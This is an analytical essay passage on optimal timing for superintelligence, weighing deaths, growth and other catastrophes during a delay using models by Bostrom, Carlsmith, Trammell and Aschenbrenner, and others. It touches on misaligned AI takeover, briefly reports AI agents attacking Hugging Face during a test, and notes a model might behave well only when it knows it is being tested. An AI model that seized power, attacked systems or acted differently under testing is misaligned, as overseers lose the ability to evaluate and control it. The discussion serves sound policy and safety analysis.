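In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity loses by spreading into space later than it could. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations a second out of each one. Simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support

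10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each mind lived for a century, a century's delay would lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second. For readers who doubt that simulated people count, Bostrom also gave a lower estimate that assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star. By that estimate, each second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion lives.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety far ahead of speed, because the losses from delay are a tiny share of a much larger total. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the value of the future builds up evenly over a billion years, a year's delay loses one billionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves one hundredth of it, as much as 10 million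 years of delay would lose.

(Many writers now use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* suggests calling that "astronomical stakes" and keeping the older term for the cost of delay.)

The calculation depends on counting future welfare as heavily as present welfare. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay reduces the value of the future by 1%, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify only about a year of delay. The calculation also leaves out the chance that another catastrophe happens during the delay, which could matter far more than a few burnt-out stars. Otherwise, the second premise is about as secure as it could be from this standpoint.

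### If misaligned AI builds its own civilisation

Bostrom compared a flourishing future with an empty one. That comparison suits an asteroid that kills all complex life, but Matthew Barnett objects that it doesn't suit a takeover by misaligned AI, because the AI could fill the same galaxies with its own civilisation. If the members of that civilisation had experiences and preferences that mattered, much of the value Bostrom feared losing might still exist. Barnett likens this to one human generation replacing another, since everyone alive dies in that case too.

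Suppose a future run by misaligned AI is worth a fraction *w* of one run by humans. Cutting the chance of a takeover by one percentage point then saves only 0.01 × (1 − *w*) of the future's value, which is worth 10 million × (1 − *w*) years of delay. That is still a million years if *w* is 0.9, and 10,000 years if *w* is 0.999.

Barnett therefore needs the expected value of an AI civilisation to be about as high as that of a human civilisation, or higher. He mainly argues that nobody knows what goals future AIs will have, so there is no more reason to expect a worse future from them than a better one. He suspects that people who prefer humans by default value the species for its own sake. In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he compared three moral views and thought that a significant delay for the sake of alignment was clearly beneficial on only one, which he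 did not find compelling.

Some critics reply that AIs may not be conscious, in which case a universe full of them could be worth nothing. Barnett answers that several mainstream theories of consciousness imply that advanced AIs could well be conscious, and that people who want to delay AI rarely argue otherwise in detail.

Others deny that the ignorance is symmetrical. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that which beings exist may matter much more than how many there are, and that humans who reflect carefully on their values have at least a moderate chance of reaching the same conclusions the commenter would. The richest people already devote a large part of their wealth to what they call altruism, and the commenter expects that to increase. There is no comparable evidence about what AIs would do after taking over the world. Barnett responds that AIs' values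 may be less alien than critics assume, because AIs learn from human writing.

A delay could also improve the future even if AIs ended up running it, because an AI that people had taken decades to shape would probably be a better successor than one that seized power by force. Barnett doubts that people would use the time well and thinks they might entrench their own prejudices instead. That is a reason to doubt the third premise, that waiting brings protection, but it doesn't make the lost time any harder to recover.

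Another reply is that most people alive today want humanity to continue, and on some moral views, failing to create an AI civilisation is not bad for AIs that never exist. Barnett uses a thought experiment to argue against giving the wish for human survival too much weight. In one scenario, everyone enjoys another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone has two miserable years and a painful death, and then new humans take over. He expects most people to choose the first, although it ends the human species. They probably would, but people can care about other things more than the survival of the species and still care about it a lot.

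This dispute makes the long-run case for delay hard to settle. On Bostrom's scale, even a slight expected advantage of human futures over AI ones would justify decades of delay, while a slight advantage the other way would remove that reason entirely. The critics' argument is stronger, since values that people have tried to get right are more likely to be good than values that arise by accident, but no one can say how much more likely. Barnett responds by relying more on effects that people can predict with some confidence. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for everyone alive when it happened, but he thinks delay would also be bad for them.

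### People who die during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a successful AI transition would have saved them, a later one would come too late, though it would still benefit people who are alive by then.

In Barnett's example, AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve that risk. The pause would then save 1% of the world's population in expectation. But about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, would die during those ten years. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the pause would result in over eight times as many deaths as it prevented.

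For that "if" to hold, AI would have to prevent nearly all deaths, including those from old age, and not just add a few years to most lives. Even if drug testing means cures arrive ten years after advanced AI, a one-year delay to AI still delays the cures by one year, and another year's worth of people die without them.

The example also starts with a low risk that falls slowly. To see what happens in general, consider someone who wants the best chance of surviving until a successful transition and then living through it. Let *h* be their hazard rate, in this case the chance per year that they die of something else, and let *r*(*t*) be the risk that the transition kills everyone if it happens after *t* years. Their chance of getting through is

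*C*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*(*t*)).

The first factor falls as they wait, because they may die. The second rises if safety improves. Differentiating gives

*C*′(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (−*r*′(*t*) − *h* × (1 − *r*(*t*))),

which is positive as long as

−*r*′(*t*) / (1 − *r*(*t*)) > *h*.

The left side is the percentage by which another year improves the odds of success. A person should keep waiting while that is larger than their annual chance of dying, and stop when the two are equal. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, and added that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk.

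Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, and that *h* is 0.75% a year. If the risk shrinks at a continuous rate *k*, the condition for going ahead is met once the risk falls to *h*/(*h* + *k*). Here *k* is (ln 2)/5, or about 0.139, so the risk has to fall to 0.0075/0.146, or 5.1%, which takes about 9.8 years. Waiting that long raises the person's chance of survival from 80% to 88%.

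A much longer delay would be a mistake for this person. The first five years of delay cut the risk by 10 percentage points, the next five by 5, and the five after that by only 2.5, but between 3% and 4% of people die in each five-year period. A delay of more than about 29 years would leave the person worse off than no delay, even though the transition would by then be almost perfectly safe.

The same formula gives a best wait of about 124 years if each year of delay loses a billionth of the long-run future's value instead of 0.75% of the people. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore disagree by more than a century about how long to delay it.

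### Bostrom's case for moving soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom takes a different standpoint from his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery, but will also die without it.

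His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that age, the chance of dying is around 0.07% a year, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years if it never rose. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

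(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom adds that even a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could accept a still higher chance of misalignment.

The figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait and launch later, so Bostrom next asks how long a delay should last. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today and *k* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before the transition, which is 1/40 or 2.5%, and *m*₁ the rate after it, which is 1/1,400. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

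(1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that is negative. The next table applies this formula to several starting points.

| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 5% a year | By 20% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | No delay | 3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 7 years | 1.7 years |
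| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 9 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, people soon have most of the benefit of waiting, and if it hardly improves, they die without gaining much from the delay. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually under ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

The formula also implies that people should launch AI once the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*), however dangerous AI was to begin with. If the risk falls by 20% a year, this threshold is about 10%. If it falls by only 5% a year, the threshold is 32%, because many people would die before the risk fell much lower. Bostrom would say only that launching at that point is better for the people concerned than waiting longer, not that a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is safe.

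He then adds complications. Some people care less about years in the distant future, which makes centuries of extra life less attractive and favours waiting. Life after the transition might be better as well as longer, which favours going sooner. Take a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

| Assumption about success | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 9.4 years |
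| The same, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, and life becomes twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same discount, and life becomes almost infinitely good | 3.6 years |
| Life expectancy of only 60 years, with no discount | 19.5 years |

In this example, even an almost infinitely good life doesn't justify launching at once, because the person has to survive the launch to enjoy it. In the last row, which may be the most important, a person who expects AI to cure many diseases but not ageing should want to wait about twice as long as one who expects to live for a thousand years. Bostrom's case for moving soon therefore depends on optimism about medicine as well as worry about death.

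Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom accounts for this by giving extra years less weight the more of them a person already has. This makes the best delays longer, but the overall pattern changes little with the degree of caution that health economists typically measure.

### A short pause at the end

In the formula above, safety improves at a steady rate, which Bostrom thinks is unrealistic. Before researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, they must work with weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have it, they can examine it directly and use it to speed up their own work. He therefore expects weeks to months of rapid progress, then a year of good progress, and then diminishing returns.

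In this version of Bostrom's model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years between building the system and putting it to wide use. It can even make sense to develop the system faster than people otherwise would, to reach the productive stage sooner. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results, so people launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

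On Bostrom's assumptions, a delay would improve safety more just after researchers have the finished system than it would today, and anyone who wants to slow frontier development now should take this seriously. Gan's model favoured an early pause, as long as its lessons did not become obsolete. The results differ mainly because Gan's AI can cause a catastrophe at any point as its capabilities grow, while Bostrom's model puts all of the danger from AI into a single launch and treats a finished system that nobody has deployed as harmless. That assumption is optimistic, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

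Better medicine would change the result more than better tests would. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Bostrom says it might then make sense to wait 50 years, because the wait would carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years does now. The best delay would be shorter in a more dangerous world, such as one in which many people could make biological weapons.

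### How many people would die

Carlsmith accepts the basic logic but thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is "importantly" too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. If a successful transition would end these deaths, delay is worthwhile for people alive today as long as it cuts the risk from AI by roughly 0.75 percentage points for each year of delay. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy if the risk starts moderately high, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

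Bostrom's constant death rate gives people the correct average of 40 more years, but it has far too many of them dying early. It implies that 22% of the people alive today will die within ten years, compared with 7% at the current rate. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply with age, so Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years. Over a delay of several decades, today's population would grow old, and its death rate would rise towards Bostrom's and then exceed it.

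The choice between them makes a large difference. The next table shows the chance that a person lives to see a successful transition, again assuming that the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years.

| Delay | Risk at the transition | Chance of getting through, with a death rate of 0.75% | With a death rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 years | 15% | 84% | 81% |
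| 5 years | 10% | 87% | 79% |
| 10 years | 5% | 88% | 74% |
| 20 years | 1.3% | 85% | 60% |
| 40 years | 0.1% | 74% | 37% |

The best delay is 9.8 years with Carlsmith's death rate and 1.9 years with Bostrom's, which is higher. At Bostrom's rate, even a five-year delay would leave people slightly worse off than no delay. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei asks for, would leave people better off at both rates, but Lifland's slowdown of many years would do so only at Carlsmith's.

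Some advocates of waiting suggest that people who want to see the far future should have their bodies frozen if they die during a delay, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Death would then be partly reversible, which would strengthen premise 2. If everyone did this and it worked half the time, the effective death rate would halve and the best delay in the example would grow from 9.8 years to 14.6. Carlsmith thinks the chance of success is well below half, partly because the main providers have not shown that their methods preserve the connections between brain cells.

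### Whose interests count

Using an average death rate also obscures a conflict between people with different risks of dying. In the same example, a 25-year-old American man has about a 4% chance of dying in the next 20 years, so he should want to wait around 18 years. Anyone whose chance of dying is above about 3.5% a year should want the transition immediately. Bostrom argues that, in general, the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. He concludes that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members, as many people think it should, ought to move faster than it would if it considered only averages.

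Bostrom rejects the view that someone who has reached 70 may already have had a full life, and that dying at 20 is much worse than dying at 80. On that view, the young would count for more and the best delay would be considerably longer. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the transition is supposed to end. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently didn't feel that their lives were complete.

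Family ties probably do not settle whether to slow AI. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry so that she can benefit.

The averages raise a more serious problem of fairness. If there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, life expectancy is the same as if 97% of people were certain to die and the rest to live for 1,400 years. Either way the average is 42 years, slightly better than 40. Hardly anyone would accept the second policy, and one critic has accused Bostrom of writing a justification for the few who would. He answers that 97% is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, not a risk he meant as acceptable, and that he built his later models because the first one leaves so much out.

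Carlsmith objects to the whole approach because it leaves out future people when the question is whether humanity survives, which Carlsmith calls "a morally glaring omission". Carlsmith also objects that people do not behave as they should according to Bostrom's models. If a successful transition offered each person a thousand good years, anyone who cared about their own interests would organise their life around surviving until then. Almost nobody does, and Carlsmith isn't convinced that they are making a mistake by their own standards. Haggstrom, for example, is 58, older than most people, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be keener than most on speed. But in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

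The first objection isn't decisive, because Bostrom doesn't claim to have given the whole answer. In the online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and explains that he put off the analysis of existential risk because the text was already so long. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expects people to quote it as support for acceleration anyway. They may well do so, but that would be a misuse of the paper.

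The interests of people alive today count on almost any moral view, so supporters of slowing AI can't answer Bostrom by appealing only to the next billion years. They can say that a delay of several years is probably good for present people too, if the risk is substantial and falls quickly. For a delay of several decades, they usually have to admit that it would sacrifice many people alive now for future generations. That sacrifice may be justified, but this would not make its costs recoverable.

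### How much growth is worth how much risk

Delay also costs money by postponing economic growth. This loss fits premise 2 better than deaths do, because survivors can enjoy the growth when it comes. Economists have asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept to have that growth sooner.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Chad Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

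A simple calculation shows why. Let *g* be the growth in consumption that AI adds each year, *δ* the annual risk of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI makes people richer by *g* but costs them *δ* × *v*, so they should keep going while

*g* > *δ* × *v*.

Suppose that *g* is 8%, *δ* is 1% and *v* starts at 5. People should begin, because *g* is greater than *δ* × *v*, which is 5%. But *v* rises as they get richer, since they have more to lose and gain less from extra income, and they should stop when it reaches 8. How quickly it rises depends on *γ*, their relative risk aversion from the previous section. If *γ* is 1, *v* reaches 8 when consumption has grown twentyfold. That takes about 37 years, during which humanity runs a 31% risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, *v* reaches 8 when consumption is only 50% higher, which takes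 five years and carries a risk of about 5%.

A modest disagreement about the value of money therefore changes the gamble with human survival from one in three to one in twenty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending heavily on AI safety, and that in some cases a typical person would prefer that nobody developed AI capable of replacing all human labour.

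Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Extra income matters less as people get richer, but extra years of healthy life may not lose their value as quickly. A person who only wanted to maximise their expected lifespan would accept up to a 50% risk of death for a technology that doubled their remaining years, however rich they were.

Growth alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to hurry, and most of the case for speed on behalf of present people rests on medicine. Supporters of slowing can reduce the harm from delay by continuing to use weaker AI to develop treatments. Carlsmith notes that the case for slowing becomes stronger if such tools can lower the death rate. Bostrom doubts they would do so quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

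## Other catastrophes that could strike during a delay

Lost growth and late cures would seriously harm people alive today but leave humanity's long-run future almost intact. Critics of slowing AI can also argue that delay risks irreversible losses. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could permanently end civilisation during a delay, and a successful AI transition might have prevented it. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

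If he is right, both mistakes can be permanent. But only disasters that humanity could never recover from count here, as with failures of the AI transition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year and a 5% chance that such a war would permanently end civilisation. The relevant risk is then 0.05% a year.

### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated two kinds of danger. State risk grows with the time spent in a given condition. An asteroid is more likely to hit Earth in the next twenty years than in the next ten, and the same is true of nuclear war as long as hostile countries have nuclear weapons. Step risk comes from an advance itself, however quickly or slowly people make it. If the first superintelligent AI has a flaw that leads it to seize power, and nobody fixes the flaw, the danger is the same whether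 people switch it on in 2030 or 2050.

Slowing AI prolongs exposure to state risks, which accumulate over time. It lowers the step risk, the risk from the transition to advanced AI itself, only if people use the time to make that transition safer.

| Danger | No delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| State risk of 0.1% a year | 0% | 1% |
| Pure step risk | 20% | 20% |
| Step risk that halves every five years | 20% | 5% |

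If the danger from AI were pure step risk, delay would be a mistake even if that risk were 20%, because people would face the same risk later and run an extra 1% risk from other catastrophes first. Likewise, in Gan's model, a pause slightly raised the risk if people learned nothing from safety research.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes how a technology that starts out dangerous could become safe over time. Each period brings some chance of this, as governments build institutions and researchers find technical fixes. That chance may be lower once the technology is in wide use, because large-scale harms are harder to mitigate. A 13% chance each year would halve the risk roughly every five years.

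Bostrom judged the risks the world faces while it waits for advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from a reading group on his book, reports an objection by Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the idea that something stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, waiting could be more dangerous than Bostrom thought. This is a weak reason to hurry, though, because the obstacle may lie far in the past, for example if life almost never begins.

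### When faster progress lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the most careful version of the critics' case. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Let *A* be the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) the hazard rate at that level, and *v*(*A*) the speed at which society passes through it. The total hazard is

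*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*,

and the chance that civilisation survives indefinitely is e^(−*X*). Society passes through every level once, so going faster means spending less time at each.

Suppose the world faces a risk of 0.1% a year for 20 years, then 0.5% a year for another 20, and is safe after that. The total hazard is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. If society gets through the first stage in 10 years, the riskier stage begins sooner, which will alarm people, but the total falls to 0.11. If society stops for good at any stage that carries some risk, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary halt adds only the hazard for the years it lasts.

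This model gives no reason to expect that the later stages will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. If *x* is the share of possible consumption that it keeps, the hazard rate is

*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *δ̄* sets the overall scale, *α* is how strongly technology raises the risk and *β*, which is larger than *α*, is how strongly sacrifice lowers it. A poor society takes the risks because it needs the income, while a rich one pays for safety. Risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. It falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting only if *γ*, the relative risk aversion from earlier sections, is above 1.

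In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. From these figures, we calculate that a ten-year halt at today's level of technology would add 1 percentage point to the total hazard and lower the chance of survival to about 64.4%. The halt would offset this if it raised the chance of a safe AI transition from 80% to 80.8%.

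Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risk, by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk of covering the same ground by 2^(*ζ* − 1):

- If *ζ* is below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk.
- If *ζ* is exactly 1, speed makes no difference, which is the case of pure step risk.
- If *ζ* is above 1, faster progress raises the total risk.

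Speed looks better when a government responds well to danger. Once the government is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), which is 5 with the values in their simulation. They warn that this result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. It would not hold for equipment that every laboratory has to buy its own copy of.

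Supporters of slowing AI in effect claim that *ζ* is well above 1, because developers who release models in quick succession have less time to make each one safe. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that risk is typically lowest at a positive rate of technological growth, and that this rate may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes the paper to show that slowing progress usually makes disaster more likely.

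The safest speed of AI progress can be above zero and still be slower than today's. Let *v* be the speed of progress relative to today's, and suppose that the total hazard is 0.05/*v* from state risk plus 0.2 × *v* from step risk, which is the case where *ζ* is 2. The total is lowest at *v* = 0.5, so slowing to half today's speed would be safest. If the state risk were 0.8 instead of 0.05, the safest speed would be twice today's, which would favor speeding up.

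### Why the result may not carry over to AI

The case for speed in these models is about accelerating all technology together, and slowing frontier AI would be much narrower. Vaccine research and disease monitoring could continue, though without help from stronger AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back the tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may well lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology. They support safety measures that are well targeted and slow general progress only a little. Slowing frontier AI is hard to judge by this standard, because it could be well targeted at the danger and still hold back research in many other fields.

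They also give an example in which growing too fast is fatal. Suppose the hazard rate at time *t* is *A*/(1 + *t*)², so more advanced technology is always riskier but protection improves only with time. If *A* grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is 2 and civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving. If *A* grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and civilisation is doomed. Supporters of slowing AI believe the world is more like this example, since protection would come from safety research and new institutions, which take time.

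The reassuring results with policy assume a government that responds sensibly to risk, even if it cares little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that policy failures could reduce or even reverse the benefit of speed. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft, described one such failure, in which countries may spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they become. This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI, since fear of rivals is one of the main reasons companies and governments give for not slowing down.

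The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to an early draft by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, according to a forum post titled *Summary*. He objected that the draft treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model, in which technology raises the hazard directly, withstands this objection.

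### How long civilisation should wait

We can apply the same rule to civilisation as to a person deciding how long to wait if we replace the person's yearly chance of dying with civilisation's yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe.

Suppose again that the transition risk is 20% today and halves every five years, and that a successful transition would end all other existential risk.

| Background risk per year | Best delay | Transition risk by then | Chance of getting through |
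|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 28 years | 0.4% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 24 years | 0.7% | 97% |
| 0.3% | 16 years | 2.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 8 years | 6.7% | 86% |
| 3% | 10 months | 18% | 80% |

Without any delay, civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, it would have to wait more than two centuries before delay left it worse off than going ahead at once. At 1% a year, this would take only about 21 years.

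Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century, for the existential risk from everything except AI. He rounded this up from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of about 6% for the century. On that figure, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years and possibly for much longer. In the example above, the risk from AI falls by more than two percentage points in the first year.

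How quickly AI becomes safer matters as much as the background risk. If the transition risk halved only every 20 years, a background risk of 0.1% would justify a delay of about 57 years, but one of 1% would not justify any delay.

Carlsmith also criticises advocates who would restrain AI even if its risk were 1% or less, or until someone produced something like a formal proof of safety. If the risk began at 1% and halved every five years, the best delay at his background rate would be less than two and a half years. If the risk began at 20% and fell at the same rate, waiting for it to reach 0.001% would take about 71 years. The last 47 of those years would reduce the risk from AI by 0.7 percentage points and add nearly 5 points of risk from everything else.

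### The worked example with a second danger

In the option-value example, going ahead at once is worth 20, and waiting for a warning that catches 10% of the bad cases is worth 24.7. Now let *b* be the chance that some other catastrophe strikes during the wait and causes a loss of 300, as large as the loss from a failed transition. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *b*) × 24.7 − 300*b*,

which is more than 20 only if *b* is below 4.7/324.7, or about 1.4%. A small chance of another disaster is enough to cancel the gain, because the warning itself is poor. If it caught half of the bad cases, waiting would still be better up to a chance of about 7.9%.

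This condition is harder to meet the longer people have to wait for the warning. At Carlsmith's rate, the risk is 0.1% over one year and 1% over ten, so even the poor warning justifies either wait. At 1% a year, the risk over ten years is about 9.5%, and the warning would have to catch about 61% of the bad cases to be worth waiting for.

### Whether AI raises or removes the background risk

Both calculations treat the background risk as fixed until AI removes it. Carlsmith doubts both parts of that assumption.

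Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may be rising significantly as AI gives more people the relevant skills, and that defences may not keep up. This is his biggest reason to doubt that even a well-coordinated world would slow AI for several years, though he guesses that the early gains from safety research would still outweigh the added risk. If existing AI has already tripled the background risk from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, the best delay in the example falls from 24 years to 16. If the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years, the best delay is about 12 years.

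If people are going to pause AI, a rising background risk is also a reason to do it earlier. The world is safer during a pause that begins before AI has spread dangerous skills than during one that begins afterwards. But even an early pause can't recall models whose weights are already public, and biology will advance without stronger AI.

The slowdown could change the background risk. Carlsmith points out that people could use weaker AI to strengthen their defences in the meantime, which would make a longer delay tolerable. But if governments enforced an international agreement by sabotaging or bombing data centres, they might start the kind of war that critics of delay worry about.

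Advanced AI might also fail to make the world safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a scenario in which an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption adds to existential risk. The AI may then underestimate the danger and never act to reduce it. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to help make civilisation much safer eventually, but would not be surprised if the first years after its arrival were still dangerous.

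If AI would take ten years to end the background risk, no matter when AI arrives, a year's delay still adds one year of exposure, so the calculation does not change. But if AI would never remove part of the risk, people face that part whether or not they wait, so only the rest counts against waiting. With a background risk of 0.1%, an AI that removed only half of it would make the best delay 29 years instead of 24. In the option-value example, if going ahead at once would prevent only half of the other disasters, the highest acceptable chance of such a disaster during the wait roughly doubles, from 1.4% to 2.9%.

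### How much anyone knows about the background risk

The best-founded estimate covers only natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, put the natural risk of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. They used the record of large natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive. If this were the only danger during the delay, the best delay in the example would be at least 73 years.

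Ord's 6% a century is around 500 times higher, so nearly all of it has to come from human activity, for which there is no comparable record. His figure is a considered personal judgement. Carlsmith rounded up a judgement to get 0.1% a year. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed the same rate in his 2007 review of climate change, to decide how much weight to give future generations. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the rate is right. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the settings of their simulation to match Stern's figure, so their 65% chance of survival does not support it either.

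History since 1945 does little to narrow the range. Civilisation would have had a 92% chance of surviving the 81 years since then if the risk had been 0.1% a year, and a 44% chance if it had been 1%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one only about a two in three chance. Even that shift may be too large, because nobody would be around to record a failure to survive. The past is an even worse guide to the risk of engineered pandemics, which AI seems most likely to be increasing, because until recently few people had the means to cause one.

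## Slowdowns that could become permanent

Critics worry that a slowdown could itself cause permanent harm, apart from any war or disease that might strike while it lasts. A temporary limit on AI could become a permanent ban, or governments could enforce it with powers that nobody can later take away from them. If either is likely, slowing AI may itself be irreversible, and the irreversibility argument can be used against it.

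### Bans that never end

wolajacy feared that a pause would stop AI progress by frightening investors. Laws could do the same thing more gradually. Suppose that a government bans the training of more powerful models until developers can show that such models would be safe, and expects this to take six months. Six months later nobody can show it, because a model might behave well only when it can tell that people are testing it. An official who lifts the ban will take the blame for any disaster, while nobody will blame an official who extends it for cures that never arrived. By then the ban also has supporters who hardly think about takeover, such as workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI.

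Something similar happened to nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to abandon nuclear energy altogether, and the last reactors closed in 2023. The United States never banned new reactors, but its regulators kept adding requirements, and its nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. (Cheap gas is part of the reason too.)

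Other moratoriums ended quickly. Biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, agreed on safety rules the next year, and resumed most of the experiments. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961. A 1963 treaty, however, has kept its members from testing above ground ever since.

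These cases are too few and too different to estimate the probability that an AI slowdown would become permanent. The bans that lasted mostly covered things that few people badly wanted or that had substitutes. Germany could burn coal or buy electricity from France, and countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground could still test them underground. Advanced AI would be far more valuable, so there would be more pressure to lift a ban. A ban in one country also would not deprive humanity of the technology.

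Supporters of slowing can correctly reply that a parliament can repeal a law, whereas extinction is irreversible. But people could keep the power to repeal a ban and never use it, which would have the same result as losing that power.

Suppose a worldwide ban has a 3% chance of ending each year. It would last 33 years on average, with about a 5% chance of lasting more than a century. Many people alive today would die before it ended. Later generations would still get advanced AI unless some other catastrophe came first, and the chance of such a catastrophe is only about 3% at Carlsmith's background rate of 0.1% a year. The ban could last forever only if the chance of repeal kept shrinking towards zero.

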